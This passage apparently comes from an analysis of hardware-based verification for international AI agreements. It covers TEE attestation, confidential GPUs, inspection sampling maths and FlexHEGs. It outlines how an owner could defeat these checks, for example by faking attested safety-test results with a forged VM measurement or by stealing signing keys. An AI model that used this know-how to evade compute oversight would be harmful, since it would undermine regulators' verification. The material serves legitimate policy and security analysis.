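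Ansari considers Nvidia's GPUs the most relevant hardware because their TEE is on the AI chip itself, and AMD's SEV-SNP less relevant because it attests mainly to the CPU. But a regulator using Nvidia's confidential mode would also depend on the host TEE. Ansari's claim that confidential mode does not support several GPUs at once is out of date, as Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU tests show. However, a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs, and each eight-GPU VM would attest only to its own part of the run.

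*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips sign certificates describing their work. A certificate could state which code and data produced a model. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved firmware, might prevent the owner from leaving out certificates for forbidden work. Regulators could then run tests on the declared models without receiving a copy.

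Baker and colleagues also warn of "severe" security problems with relying on the chips themselves or on the CPUs in the same cluster. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Many hardware flaws are permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A treaty partner may also distrust the company that designed or made the chips. They conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent checks built into AI chips unless there is a major effort to improve the hardware, though existing features might turn out to be secure enough.

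Suppose a regulator requires a company to run a safety test in an approved VM. With DDRop, one of the 2026 attacks, the company could launch a VM that invents the test results and give it the approved VM's measurement. The regulator would receive a false report with a genuine signature. Encrypting the GPU's traffic would not help, because the company's own software would be at both ends.

#### What inspections can add

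Ansari argues that verification hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material. This is the strongest case for giving attestation some weight even against a hostile owner, but the argument depends on how many machines the owner has to alter.

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 servers and inspectors examine 300 at random. If the owner has to tamper with 100 servers to cheat, the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

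1 − (1 − 100/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

An attacker who steals the signing key from one altered server could sign any number of false reports, and a sample of 300 of the 10,000 servers has only a 3 percent chance of including that server.

If the treaty registers every processor on an allowlist and requires a separate report from each, the owner has to steal a key from every processor it wants to impersonate. Inspectors would also need seals or cameras that show whether anyone has opened a server, because an attacker can remove the interposer after extracting the key. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras for this.

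Other proposed methods do not depend on the host TEE or the GPU's own security features, so a false CPU report would not defeat them. Devices that both sides have inspected could sample the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use. A separate cluster, guarded by both sides, could repeat random parts of a training run to check whether the results match. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services would provide further evidence. Most of the technical methods still need development.

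Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would enforce or verify rules through a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure around the AI chip. They could support claims about all significant work in a particular data center, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They could not reveal what happens in data centers without the devices, where a government might continue work in secret. Attestation has the same limit, since a chip the owner never declared does not have to produce a report.
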